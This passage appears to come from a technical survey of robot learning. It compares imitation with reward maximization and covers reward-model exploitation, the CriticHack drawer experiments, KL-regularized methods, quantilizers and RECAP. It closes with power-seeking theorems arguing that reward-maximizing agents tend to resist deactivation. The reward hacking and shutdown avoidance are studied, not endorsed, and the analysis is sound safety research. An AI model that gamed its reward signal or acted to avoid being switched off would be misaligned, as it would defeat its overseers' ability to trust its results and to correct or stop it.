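Some developers replace the hand-written simulator with a world model, a network trained on recordings to predict what happens next. A policy can then practise inside the model, but it can also learn to exploit the model's mistakes. In a case that Dharna and colleagues retell, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a policy inside a learned model of the video game Doom. The policy found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing and made half-formed fireballs vanish, which doesn't work in the real game.

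*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adapts the definition of a hackable reward to this problem. The adapted definition involves one reward and two versions of the physics, the model's and the world's. The model is exploitable if some policy is better than another in the model but worse in the world. The main theorem is that every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the world does, or all policies are equally good in the model or in the world. The theorem requires only that the available policies include every small adjustment of at least one policy.

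The proof uses small changes to a policy's probabilities. At any policy, the direction of change that raises the return fastest in the model may differ from the one that raises it fastest in the world. If the directions differ at any policy, some small step raises the return in the model while lowering it in the world, and the policies before and after that step are the pair the definition requires. If the directions are the same at every policy, all policies rank the same in the model and in the world. The problem remains when only nearly optimal policies are considered.

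Small disagreements may not matter, so the paper also derives a "safe horizon". Suppose that the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and that the model's probability for any possible next event is off by at most δ. The discount factor γ gives an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead matter. The model and the world never disagree about two policies by more than ε each if:

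> 1/(1 − γ) ≤ H, where H = [ 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

With ε = 1, the most reward a single step can give, and a model error δ of 1%, the safe horizon H is 11 steps, or about one second at ten commands a second. Reducing the error a hundredfold, to 0.01%, extends the horizon to 101 steps. HIL-SERL's discount factor of 0.97 corresponds to 33 steps, so a world model used with that setting would need an error below about 0.1% to have the same guarantee.

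This is a worst-case guarantee, and a particular world model may be safe for much longer. The theory also assumes a finite number of situations and actions, but a robot's positions and movements are continuous. Still, it is a reason to distrust long practice sessions inside a model that seems accurate from one step to the next.

### A reward model that confuses two drawers

A learned success classifier can score only what its camera shows. In *PAKT* the camera is on the robot's wrist, so damage outside its view can't lower the reward. Newer reward models score many tasks from a video of the attempt and a written instruction.

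Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different team from HIL-SERL's, tested what happens when a robot trains on such a model in *CriticHack*. The task was to open the middle of several drawers. They fine-tuned an imitation-trained policy in simulation for 5,040 attempts, using the score from a reward model called Robometer as the reward. For comparison, they did the same with the simulator's record of how far the middle drawer had opened. They then ran the policies on a real arm, without further training, for 120 trials per type of reward.

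| Training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Then Robometer's score | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Then the simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

"Wrong drawer" means the robot failed the task and opened the upper drawer instead. Training on Robometer made the real arm do this nearly three times as often, while training on the simulator's record made little difference. Over 120 trials each, the two training methods differed by 14 percentage points on the real arm, give or take about 10. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, had a similar effect in simulation.

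A developer could easily have missed the problem, because the success rate went up too. Robometer's accuracy also looked good, since it scored a random success by the original policy above a random failure 85% of the time. But most of those failures were attempts that made no progress, which are easy to recognize. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

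Training reinforced choosing the wrong drawer even though Robometer scored it slightly lower than success. The average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong drawers and 0.32 for all attempts. Successes and wrong drawers both scored about 0.3 above the average attempt, so both became more common, replacing attempts that made no progress. In general, at least early in training, an outcome becomes more common if it scores above the outcomes it can replace.

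Luo and colleagues applied this rule to a second simulated task, stacking one of two cubes on a block. Before training, they predicted that Robometer would reinforce stacking the wrong cube in one of three arrangements. In that arrangement, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts, and in the other two they fell to zero. A correct prediction made before training is much better evidence for the rule than an explanation fitted to the results afterwards.

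### Res-HIL and the forced lid

The real arm in the drawer experiment had learned its bad habit in simulation. A possible case from practice on a physical robot comes from Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, a system from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich. Res-HIL keeps a cloned policy fixed and learns a correction to add to its actions:

> action = a_base + a_res

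Here a_base is the cloned policy's action and a_res is a correction from a second network. The correction starts at zero, so at first the robot behaves exactly like the cloned policy. Training then moves the correction towards actions with a higher estimated return, with a small penalty on its size. Another term pulls the combined action towards the actions people chose in the demonstrations and when they took over.

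The operator takes over when failure or damage looks likely, and the program subtracts a penalty from the rewards for the three steps before that:

> penalty = 0.05 × 0.6^i, for i = 0, 1, 2

The last step before the intervention (i = 0) loses 0.05, the step before that loses 0.03, and the one before that loses 0.018. Only the first two interventions in an attempt count, so the penalties total at most 0.196. Success adds 10 to the reward and failure subtracts 2, so the penalty can mark the actions that were leading to trouble without outweighing the main reward.

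The team tested Res-HIL on five tasks with 20 demonstrations each. Two were an easier and a harder version of inserting a peg. Two involved routing a cable around an obstacle and plugging it in, with two or three cameras. The fifth was fitting a lid into a vent. Training lasted 20 minutes for the easier peg and 45 minutes for the other tasks. The team repeated each training run three times and tested from 50 starting positions. Success rates differed by at most four percentage points between repeats.

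| Task | Cloning, 20 demonstrations | Cloning, 100 demonstrations | HIL-SERL | Res-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg, easier | 36% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Peg, harder | 28% | 60% | 94% | 96% |
| Vent lid | 44% | 80% | 84% | 100% |
| Cable, two cameras | 46% | 80% | 0% | 88% |
| Cable, three cameras | 70% | 92% | 0% | 100% |

Res-HIL also learned faster than HIL-SERL. After ten minutes, it succeeded 92% of the time on the three-camera cable task and 64% on the harder peg task, compared with HIL-SERL's 0% and 30%. Copying the human corrections mattered most. Without it, success on the easier peg task reached only 20% in 30 minutes, compared with 92% without the intervention penalty.

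The lid has to go in one edge at a time. Pushing it straight through the opening could damage the parts, so the team counted that as a failure. HIL-SERL got the lid in every time, but it pushed the lid straight through in 16% of trials, so its success rate under this rule was 84%.

Whether this counts as reward exploitation depends on what earned reward during training, which Iavorskaia and colleagues don't report. If any lid in the opening earned the full reward, the robot was rewarded for something its designers had forbidden. It may also have had an incentive to hurry. With seven commands a second and a discount factor of 0.97, success after two seconds (roughly HIL-SERL's average for successful insertions) is worth about 2.3 times as much as success after six (roughly Res-HIL's). But if the training reward required the right order, the forced lids were ordinary mistakes.

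Res-HIL never forced the lid in its final tests. Its cloned policy had learned from demonstrations in which one edge went in first, and small corrections probably didn't change that order. Imitation could therefore have protected the parts even if the reward didn't depend on the order.

### Why few physical cases are in print

Most of the famous cases come from simulation, and published cases on physical robots seem to be few. But exploitation can also happen on physical hardware. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment by Bird and Layzell (2002), who used an evolutionary search to design a real circuit that would produce a steady signal. Some of the resulting circuits instead worked as radio receivers. They amplified signals from nearby computers, which were steady enough over the two-millisecond test.

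There may be fewer cases on real robots because training is short and someone is usually watching, but underreporting probably explains some of the difference. If HIL-SERL's operator notices a false success, they normally add examples to the classifier and continue, and the published results come from the repaired version. Dharna and colleagues found that researchers seldom document such behaviour formally and mostly pass it on as anecdotes. Of the 26 accounts they collected, 16 had not been documented before.

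Loose definitions of success can also hide reward exploitation. If Iavorskaia and colleagues had counted every lid that ended up in the opening as a success, HIL-SERL would have scored 100% and the forced insertions would have gone unnoticed. The small number of published cases is therefore weak evidence about how often robots exploit their rewards.

### Defences and their limits

Rewarding only the finished task removes the kind of formula that the brick-flipping arm exploited. But the robot may again take a long time to succeed for the first time, and something still has to judge correctly whether the task is finished. In the drawer experiment, Robometer already gave only a single score at the end of each attempt, so removing rewards for partial progress wouldn't have helped.

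Developers can also train the success classifier on the robot's own attempts. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes VICE, a 2018 method that keeps updating its classifier with situations the robot reaches, labelled as failures. If the robot finds a view that the classifier wrongly classifies as success, that view soon becomes an example of failure. But genuine successes get the same label. As the robot improves, its attempts look more like the examples of success, and the classifier has more difficulty telling the two apart.

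Examples of failure help only if they resemble the failures the robot will produce. RoboReward used a wider range of failures, including "counterfactual" ones, in which a video of one task is paired with an instruction for another. In *CriticHack*, RoboReward-8B still gave successes and attempts on the wrong drawer the same average score, 0.95, although training on mismatched instructions should help with that error.

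Human labels are more reliable for mistakes that people can see, but they are slow to collect. At ten seconds per video, labelling the 5,040 attempts in one drawer training run would take 14 hours. Luo and colleagues suggest labelling only the original policy's attempts, of which they used 120 to 512. Developers can then check whether the reward model scores any kind of failure higher than the outcomes that failure could replace. The check was correct in all nine of the team's studies, including seven in which the team made the prediction before training. But it can find only failures that the original policy produces and that somebody thinks to label separately.

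The same team found a fix for simulated training. After each attempt, the program puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its starting place and re-renders the images for Robometer to score. The upper drawer, which was already partly open at the start, then looks untouched, and the average score for wrong-drawer attempts falls from 0.61 to 0.19. With this reward, the real arm opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials and succeeded in 18.3%, about the same as when the reward came from the simulator's own record. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object moved, failed because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers. The fix suits tasks where only the named objects should move, and it needs a simulator that can reset the others.

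Limiting a robot's force reduces damage but doesn't change the reward. The force cap in HIL-SERL's controller protects the hardware from many bad moves, including ones the reward encourages. But a cap doesn't keep a robot from opening the wrong drawer, which takes no more force than opening the right one, and a cap high enough for a tight insertion may also let the robot force a lid.

Developers can instead keep the robot close to its demonstrations, as Res-HIL does by making only small corrections. This works well against exploits that no demonstrator would come near, such as deliberately blocking the camera, but less well when the imitation-trained policy already produces the exploit occasionally, as the drawer policy did. Luo and colleagues found that the policy opened the wrong drawer steadily more often as training moved it away from its starting point, so gentler training only slowed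 the increase.

### What an imitator does instead

The drawer policy opened the wrong drawer in 14.1% of simulated attempts before it had received any reward. A policy trained by imitation can make this error because of careless demonstrations, a misleading cue or simple inaccuracy. Further cloning from the same demonstrations could make the policy more or less accurate, but a high Robometer score for opening the wrong drawer would not make the error more likely.

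Cloning minimizes prediction loss, and training can find shortcuts that lower this loss without learning the task. For example, the policy that repeats its previous command predicts 98% of the recorded commands correctly but never moves the arm. However, because the recordings are fixed, a cloned policy can't lower its loss by blocking a camera or opening the wrong drawer, so training gives it no incentive to fool a sensor.

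Developers can reintroduce the problem by using a faulty score to decide what the robot should imitate. In the insertion example, one round of filtering barely increased the share of fumbles, because more than 90% of attempts passed. Robometer's scores in the drawer task were much lower on average, so filtering could have a much larger effect. If developers kept each of the original drawer policy's attempts with a probability equal to its Robometer score, then trained a new policy to imitate the kept attempts, the share of successes would double to about 34%. The share of wrong drawers would also rise, from 14% to about 27%, slightly more than reinforcement learning produced.

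## Adding reward to a policy that began as an imitator

Developers can use a score to choose what a robot imitates, so imitation and reward maximization are better understood as two ends of a scale, with many current methods in between.

### A formula for the whole scale

Suppose that developers start with an imitator, π_ref, and want a policy that earns more reward without moving far from it. They can charge the policy for its distance from the imitator:

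> maximize E[ A(o, a) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with a drawn from π.

A is each action's advantage over the imitator's average, and β is the price of each unit of KL divergence. For a single decision, the best policy is:

> π(a|o) = π_ref(a|o) · exp( A(o, a)/β ) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), in *π∗0.6*, cite this as a well-known result. To prove it, call the policy on the right π̂. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives A = β·log(π̂/π_ref) + β·log Z. Substituting this for A in the objective leaves β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π̂). The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero when π equals π̂ and negative otherwise, so only π̂ maximizes the objective.

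If one action's advantage exceeds another's by d, the formula multiplies the odds of choosing the first over the second by exp(d/β). A lead of nine percentage points multiplies the odds by about 2.5 when β = 0.1 and by about 8,100 when β = 0.01. A very large β leaves the imitator nearly unchanged. As β approaches zero, the policy comes to choose only the highest-advantage action among those the imitator takes at least occasionally.

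The insertion example shows what this does when the success detector has a flaw. Method A is ordinary, B is careful, and C is a fumble that blocks the camera and makes the detector register a false success 99% of the time. Measured success can replace the advantage here because the two differ only by a constant, which Z cancels.

| β | Method A | Method B | Method C | Measured success | True success | KL divergence |
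|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (the imitator) | 69% | 30% | 1% | 91.9% | 90.9% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 43% | 2% | 92.8% | 90.8% | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.3% | 60% | 40% | 97.2% | 57.6% | 1.9 |
| Close to zero | 0% | 0% | 100% | 99% | 0% | 4.6 |

No value of β raises true success much, because the extra fumbles cancel nearly all the benefit of using the careful method more often. True success peaks at 90.92%, when β is about 0.3. Measured success keeps rising as β falls, so a developer who tuned β by the detector's output would choose the worst policy in the table.

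The same formula works well with a slightly better detector. If blocking the camera caused a false success only 95% of the time, β = 0.01 would raise true success to 94.8%. The penalty limits the effect of accurate and inaccurate scores equally.

A robot also makes many decisions in each attempt, and the divergences add up. A divergence of 0.01 per decision comes to 2 over 200 decisions, about as much as in the third row of the table. Each action can therefore stay close to the imitator's while the behaviour over a whole attempt ends up quite different.

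### Filtering, best-of-n and quantilizers

Developers can move along this scale by imitation alone, with no reward term in the loss, if they repeatedly run the latest policy and clone only the attempts measured as successes. One round hardly changes the insertion policy. After ten rounds, an ideal cloner would use method C 2% of the time, the same as with β = 0.1. After a hundred, it would use C 42% of the time and truly succeed in only 56% of attempts, which is close to what a reward maximizer with β = 0.01 would do.

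Best-of-n selection leaves the imitator's network alone. The robot's computer samples n actions from the imitator, scores each one, and executes the one with the highest score. According to *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), this limits the divergence:

> KL( best-of-n policy ‖ π_ref ) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, the limit is 1.84. The actual divergence in the insertion example is only 1.27, because there are three methods and many of the 16 samples are duplicates. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives another bound, which accounts for the imitator's probabilities and is 1.42 here. Both works are about language models, but the arithmetic is the same for a robot.

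The divergence grows slowly with n, but the rate of fumbles grows quickly. Choosing the better of two samples by measured success raises true success slightly, to 91.2%. Choosing the best of 16 lowers it to 82%, because any fumble among the samples gets the highest score and is chosen. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so the size of the fumble's lead doesn't matter.

A quantilizer ranks actions by score, keeps the top fraction q of the imitator's probability, and samples from that part at random. It is designed for cases where the score leaves out something important. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilizers in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's 2015 announcement of the paper, *New paper*, gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

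This makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the imitator. The expected value of any nonnegative cost therefore rises by at most a factor of 1/q, even if nobody thought to measure it. Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, with n in place of 1/q, because drawing n samples makes any action at most n times as likely.

In the insertion example, a quantilizer with q = 0.31 drops method A and uses B in 97% of attempts and C in 3%. Its true success rate is 92.9%, higher than any value of β achieves with the faulty detector. With q = 0.1, C takes up 10% of attempts and the true success rate falls to 86%. The right q depends on how common the fumbles are, which the developers may not know.

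The guarantee is also much weaker if the robot quantilizes each decision separately, because the factors multiply. With q = 0.5 and 200 decisions, the limit on the harm from an attempt is 2²⁰⁰ times the imitator's, which is too high to offer any protection. To keep the factor at 2, the robot would have to rank complete attempts before performing one, which requires a good simulator or world model.

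Other methods, such as Res-HIL, limit how far each movement shifts rather than how much its probability changes. Res-HIL does this by adding small corrections to a fixed imitator. A two-millimetre shift can produce an action that the imitator would never take, which makes the KL divergence infinite even though the motion looks almost the same. The limit works on tasks where a shift that small can't do much harm.

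Policy-gradient methods, such as the actor-critic algorithm described earlier, don't need a reference policy. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization, 2017) discourages large changes in any one update, but it measures them from the previous policy, not the original imitator. If each update made fumbles 20% more common, 25 updates would raise them from 1% of attempts to about 95%.

### How RECAP turns reward into a label

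Amin and colleagues at Physical Intelligence combine demonstrations, human corrections and reward in a method called RECAP (RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies). They used it to train π∗0.6, a version of the company's π0.6 model. Their reward depends only on time and the final outcome:

> r = −1 at every step before the end; then 0 for success, or −C for failure.

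A successful attempt's return is therefore minus the number of steps it took, so finishing faster raises the return and any interruption that prolongs the attempt lowers it. The failure penalty C has to be large. If every command counts as a step, a ten-minute success at 50 commands a second has a return of about −30,000. With a smaller penalty, a robot could get a higher return by failing at once than by finishing slowly.

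People judge whether each attempt succeeded. A separate network, the value function, learns to predict the remaining return from the camera images and the instruction. For an attempt that will succeed, this means predicting how many steps are left. Amin and colleagues divided the range of possible returns into 201 bins and trained the network on recorded outcomes to assign a probability to each bin.

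The value function makes it possible to judge individual actions long before the attempt ends. Suppose it predicts 300 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 230. The prediction fell by 70 over 50 steps, so the advantage is +20. If the prediction had instead risen to 310 because the robot crumpled a folded shirt, the advantage would be −60.

RECAP then converts each advantage to text. The training program adds "Advantage: positive" to the policy's input if the advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, and "Advantage: negative" if it doesn't. The policy learns by ordinary imitation to predict the recorded action from the images, the instruction and this label. When the robot is performing a task after training, the policy's input always includes "Advantage: positive". The value function isn't needed then, so it adds no computing time.

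Corrections by a human operator always get the positive label, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that operators don't always act optimally and that taking over can disrupt the robot. But labelling the corrections as positive helps the robot fix large mistakes and find solutions it wouldn't have tried.

By Bayes' rule, a policy that has learned the labels perfectly satisfies:

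> π(a | positive, o) = π_ref(a|o) · P(positive | a, o) / P(positive | o)

Here π_ref describes all the recorded data, so an ideal network would behave as if it had cloned only the positively labelled actions. This makes RECAP closely related to filtering, except that the network also trains on the rest of the data. Physical Intelligence keeps that data on the grounds that models generalize best with plenty of data, and the label indicates which examples the policy should follow.

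In the insertion example, if the detector supplied the reward and the threshold were zero, methods B and C would get the positive label and A would get the negative one. The resulting policy would match the quantilizer with q = 0.31, with a true success rate of 92.9%. If the developers then discarded the old data and repeated the process, only C would be above average, and the robot would no longer insert any parts.

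RECAP reduces this risk by keeping the earlier data. If the batches were equal in size, the ordinary attempts from the first batch would hold the average low enough for B to keep its positive label for more than 40 rounds. Amin and colleagues also restart training from the pretrained model each round, which they found helps avoid drift.

### What RECAP achieved

The tasks, which take 5 to 15 minutes each, were making espresso drinks, folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes. Amin and colleagues compared the final model with one that had the same pretraining but was fine-tuned only on demonstrations of the task. On espresso and diverse laundry, RECAP more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The final model succeeded in over 90% of attempts on every task except diverse laundry.

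One of the robots also made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. These runs are good evidence that the system is practical, though they were demonstrations and not controlled tests.

The robots practiced folding T-shirts in two rounds, each with 300 attempts on four robots and no corrections. The first round raised the success rate above 90% and the second mainly made the robots faster. Throughput rose 50% in total. For boxes, each round had 600 autonomous attempts and 360 in which an operator could take over. Throughput fell after the first round, then doubled in the second. Two rounds are too few to show how the method behaves after many.

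In another experiment, Amin and colleagues started with the shirt in a position from which the model trained on demonstrations often failed, and they counted a fold as successful only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 autonomous attempts, and without anyone demonstrating how to correct those failures, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

The team also tried two other methods on the same data for the T-shirts and shorts task. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) clones recorded actions but gives more weight to those with high advantages. The robot trained this way succeeded reasonably often but was slow. PPO was stable only with very small updates and did not perform well. However, PPO normally learns from the current policy's attempts, and most of this data came from earlier policies. The comparison therefore supports RECAP for reusing old data but is weaker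 evidence about PPO with fresh data.

RECAP still requires a lot of human work to label outcomes, intervene and reset the scene. With a ten-minute limit per attempt, one round of box assembly could take up to 160 robot hours, including 60 in which an operator is ready to take over. The tests took place in the same setting as the practice, so the success rates may not apply to a new kitchen or factory.

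### Imitators designed for later improvement

Any method that reweights an imitator's actions can work only with actions the imitator already takes. If people use a helpful strategy in 5% of attempts, there is a 60% chance that ten demonstrations won't include it. An ideal cloner trained on ten demonstrations without the strategy would never use it, so filtering the cloner's actions could not recover it.

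Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* that if a cloned policy never tries some of the demonstrator's actions, later practice can fail to bring it even to the demonstrator's performance. Adding the same amount of random noise everywhere would let the robot try the missing actions, but would also make it worse at movements it already knows.

Their solution is to add variety only where the demonstrations leave doubt about what the demonstrator would do. In the simplest case, with a finite list of actions and no prior preference among them, the probability of an action becomes:

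> (times demonstrated + 1) / (total demonstrations + number of possible actions)

If ten demonstrations all use method A out of three possible methods, this distribution gives B and C a probability of 1/13, or about 8%, each. After a thousand demonstrations of A, it gives them only 0.1% each. Wagenmaker and colleagues mix a small amount of this distribution into the ordinary clone and prove that expected performance stays within the same bound.

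Robot actions are continuous, so the practical version estimates uncertainty by training many networks on random resamples of the demonstrations. Where the networks' predictions differ, it adds more noise to the recorded actions before training the policy on them.

The team tested this on a real arm with ten demonstrations of putting toy corn in a pot. They ran each policy 100 times per task, trained a Q-function on the results, and used best-of-n selection to choose actions. In the second task, the robot had to pick up a banana, which nobody had demonstrated. Each result is the number of successes in 20 trials:

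| Task | Cloning | Cloning, then best-of-n | Posterior cloning | Posterior cloning, then best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting corn in a pot | 3 | 5 | 7 | 13 |
| Picking up a banana | 2 | 10 | 4 | 16 |

After selection, the posterior version succeeded in 29 of 40 trials and the ordinary clone in 15, a difference too large to explain by chance in the trials. The effect also appeared in simulation. Across 16 kitchen tasks, best-of-n with 2,000 practice attempts raised the ordinary clone's success rate from 22% to 36% and the posterior version's from 24% to 63%.

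In a further simulated test, using the more varied policy to supply the candidates for best-of-n raised success on a lifting task from 68% to 83%. Using that policy only to collect practice data didn't help, so the benefit came from having a wider range of candidates to score.

A wider range of actions also means that best-of-n can select more bad ones when the score is faulty. In the example with ten demonstrations of method A, an ordinary clone never fumbles, so best-of-n can't select a fumble. The posterior distribution includes fumbles because the demonstrations can't show which of the untried methods are useful. Two imitators with nearly the same success rate can therefore respond very differently when developers add reward.

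### Practice in simulation with real demonstrations as an anchor

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, use reward in simulation but keep the policy usable on a real robot by continuing to clone real demonstrations during the practice. Their method, RL-Co, first trains a vision-language-action model on 20 to 50 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones per task. In the second stage it minimizes:

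> L = L_RL + w · L_cloning

L_RL is the reinforcement learning loss from simulated attempts, L_cloning is the imitation loss on the real demonstrations, and w sets the balance.

This anchor differs from the penalty in the formula at the start of the section. It is better at preserving what the demonstrators did than at keeping the robot from learning something else. The cloning loss rises sharply if the policy drops a demonstrated action, but only a little if it adds a new one. If every demonstrated action loses 10% of its probability to new actions, the loss rises by only 0.105. The anchor also uses real images, while the reward comes from simulated ones.

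Shi and colleagues tested two models on a real arm. The table gives success rates in percent, and each figure comes from two test sessions with one trained policy:

| Task and total trials | OpenVLA: real demonstrations | Plus simulated demonstrations | RL-Co | π0.5: real demonstrations | Plus simulated demonstrations | RL-Co |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place (64) | 6.3 | 23.4 | 57.8 | 71.9 | 68.8 | 81.3 |
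| Push a named cube (60) | 20.0 | 51.7 | 68.3 | 0 | 10.0 | 18.3 |
| Open a drawer (20) | 0 | 0 | 35.0 | 0 | 10.0 | 65.0 |
| Close a drawer (20) | 10.0 | 85.0 | 95.0 | 35.0 | 95.0 | 100 |
| Average | 9.1 | 40.0 | 64.0 | 26.7 | 45.9 | 66.1 |

RL-Co had the highest success rate on every task with both models. Some of the individual differences are small given how few trials there were, and the team didn't repeat the training, but the overall advantage is hard to explain by luck. The gain on opening drawers is the clearest sign that practice added something that the 1,000 simulated demonstrations hadn't.

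Without real demonstrations in either stage, π0.5 succeeded on only 6.3% of real pick-and-place trials, compared with 81.3% for the full method. Removing them from the second stage alone also lowered the success rate substantially. Imitation was necessary in the simulator too, where a policy that started without simulated demonstrations had learned almost nothing after more than three million steps.

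### RL-100 and a thousand successes

*RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trains on real robots, achieves the highest success rates in this group. It first trains a diffusion policy to imitate demonstrations. It then alternates between collecting attempts and updating the policy from the stored data, and accepts an update only if the policy's estimated performance improves. A short period of learning directly from new attempts removes the remaining failures. Both stages of reinforcement learning apply PPO's restricted updates to each noise-removal step of the diffusion policy.

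On seven of the eight tasks, a person presses a key to give a reward of 1 when the robot succeeds. Small penalties for time and jerky movement favor quick, smooth motion. The eighth task, pushing a T-shaped block, has a reward computed from the block's position.

| Stage | Average success over eight tasks |
|---|---|
| Cloning from camera images | 45.3% |
| Cloning from 3D point clouds | 67.8% |
| After learning from stored attempts | 91.8% |
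| After learning from new attempts | 100% |

The final policies succeeded in all 1,000 test trials, on tasks that included folding towels, pouring and unscrewing. Most tasks had 50 trials per version of the policy, and a policy with a true success rate of 94% would have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding in all 50. The evidence is stronger for towel folding, where one version succeeded in all 250 trials.

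Reward also made the robot faster. It pushed the block into place 20 times in the period in which the expert who had supplied the demonstrations did so 17 times and a beginner 13 times. On box folding, the average time fell from 65.1 seconds for the imitation policy that used camera images to 41.4 seconds for the reward-trained policy. Part of the speedup came from a faster network that generates an action in one step instead of ten, but the robot also needed about a third fewer actions.

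Lei and colleagues report 12.5 hours of demonstrations, 45.3 hours of attempts for the stored data and 39.5 hours of later practice. They describe the practice as autonomous and put the human share at about 13% of the total. But on most tasks a person has to press a key to mark success, and the team lists resets as a remaining bottleneck. The human time is probably much closer to 97 hours than to 12.5.

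The imitators never got another 85 hours of demonstrations or corrections to match the extra 85 hours here, so some of the improvement over cloning could also have come from more data of any kind. It is harder to explain with more data why the robot was faster than its own demonstrator, since more recordings of the same expert wouldn't be any faster.

### Why developers add reward

Physical Intelligence argues in its announcement of *π∗0.6* (2025) that demonstrations alone can easily produce a robot that succeeds half the time, but that getting one to succeed every time at human speed is very hard. Customers need that reliability and speed. If a robot performs 20 tasks an hour, someone has to deal with two failures an hour at a 90% success rate, but only one every five hours at 99%. One person can therefore look after ten times as many robots. Greater speed lowers the cost of each task further.

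Better demonstrations, human corrections and faster playback can close part of this gap without reward. But on T-shirts and shorts, RECAP did worse when Amin and colleagues trained only on demonstrations and corrections, without the autonomous attempts. They found that the best mixture of data depends on the task, so leaving out autonomous attempts may do little harm on some tasks.

A company that stays with imitation alone should therefore expect to give up some speed and reliability, which gives its competitors a commercial reason to add reward. Its choice may also be reversed later, because anyone who has the imitator's network and can score its attempts can add reward. Lei and colleagues did this with under 100 hours of data for eight tasks.

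Such a company would also have to decide what counts as imitation. A rule against reinforcement learning losses would still allow developers to filter the robot's attempts by score, clone the best and repeat. If half the attempts pass each time, ten rounds can make a behaviour up to 1,024 times as common as it was in the original demonstrations. A rule meant to limit optimization pressure would have to cover the total amount of selection, including any before cloning starts.

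## Incentives that reward maximization can give a robot

When training selects behaviours by score, those that raise the score become more common, and some behaviours would raise it on almost any task. For example, staying switched on helps a robot both fold towels and fit gears.

Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 built a general argument on observations like this. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) summarizes the argument, usually called instrumental convergence, as the idea that some goals are useful for achieving a very wide range of other goals. Candidates include staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, acquiring resources and information, and keeping options open. If an agent is reasonably good at choosing means to its ends, an observer could therefore predict part of its behaviour without knowing anything about its final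 goals.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) separates the claim in Bostrom's version that something would be useful to an agent from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Thorstad accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Staying on is nearly obviously useful to a robot that earns reward by finishing tasks. Whether the robot will act to stay on depends on what training reinforces and what the robot is able to do.

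### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the argument into a theorem. A robot with three places to end up is enough to show how it works:

```
             +--> off  (stays off for good)
             |
   start ----+
             |
             +--> on --+--> bench A  (can stay there)
                       |
                       +--> bench B  (can stay there)
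```

Suppose the robot runs for an unlimited time and maximizes its average reward per step, so that only its final place matters. The rewards 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three final places in six ways. "Off" gets the 10 in two of them and a bench gets it in the other four, so staying on is best under four of the six reward functions.

The theorem extends this count to larger environments. For any reward function, the count covers every way of shuffling its values among the states. If one set of final places contains a relabelled copy of another, and the two sets don't overlap with each other or with the remaining options, at least as many shuffles favour the first set as the second. Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, while the rest of the environment offers many places to end up. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximizing average reward would generally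 stop people from deactivating them, "if physically possible".

They also define power as the average ability to achieve goals:

> POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[ V\*(s) − R(s) ], averaging over reward functions R

V\*(s) is the best return available from state s under the reward function R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in. The fraction, which depends on the discount factor γ, rescales the result to a single step's reward. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the "off" state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the "on" state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

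An action that leads to more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a counterexample in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3, while the other leads to a state with a power of 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3. The same numbers arise if a robot can go either straight to a corridor with two rooms or first to a lobby that leads to both the corridor and a third room. The lobby offers more choice, but if the robot gets no reward on the way, the lobby is a detour unless the third room is the best.

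Turner and colleagues' theorem covers only optimal policies, but robots rarely learn optimal ones. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace optimality with a weaker condition. They treat training as a procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a policy. The procedure is retargetable away from shutdown if some rearrangement turns every setting that leads to shutdown into one that leads elsewhere. If n rearrangements do this and no two of them ever produce the same setting, at least n times as many settings lead away from shutdown as towards it. In the diagram, the reward for "off" can be swapped with the reward for either bench, so n = 2, which matches the count of four to two.

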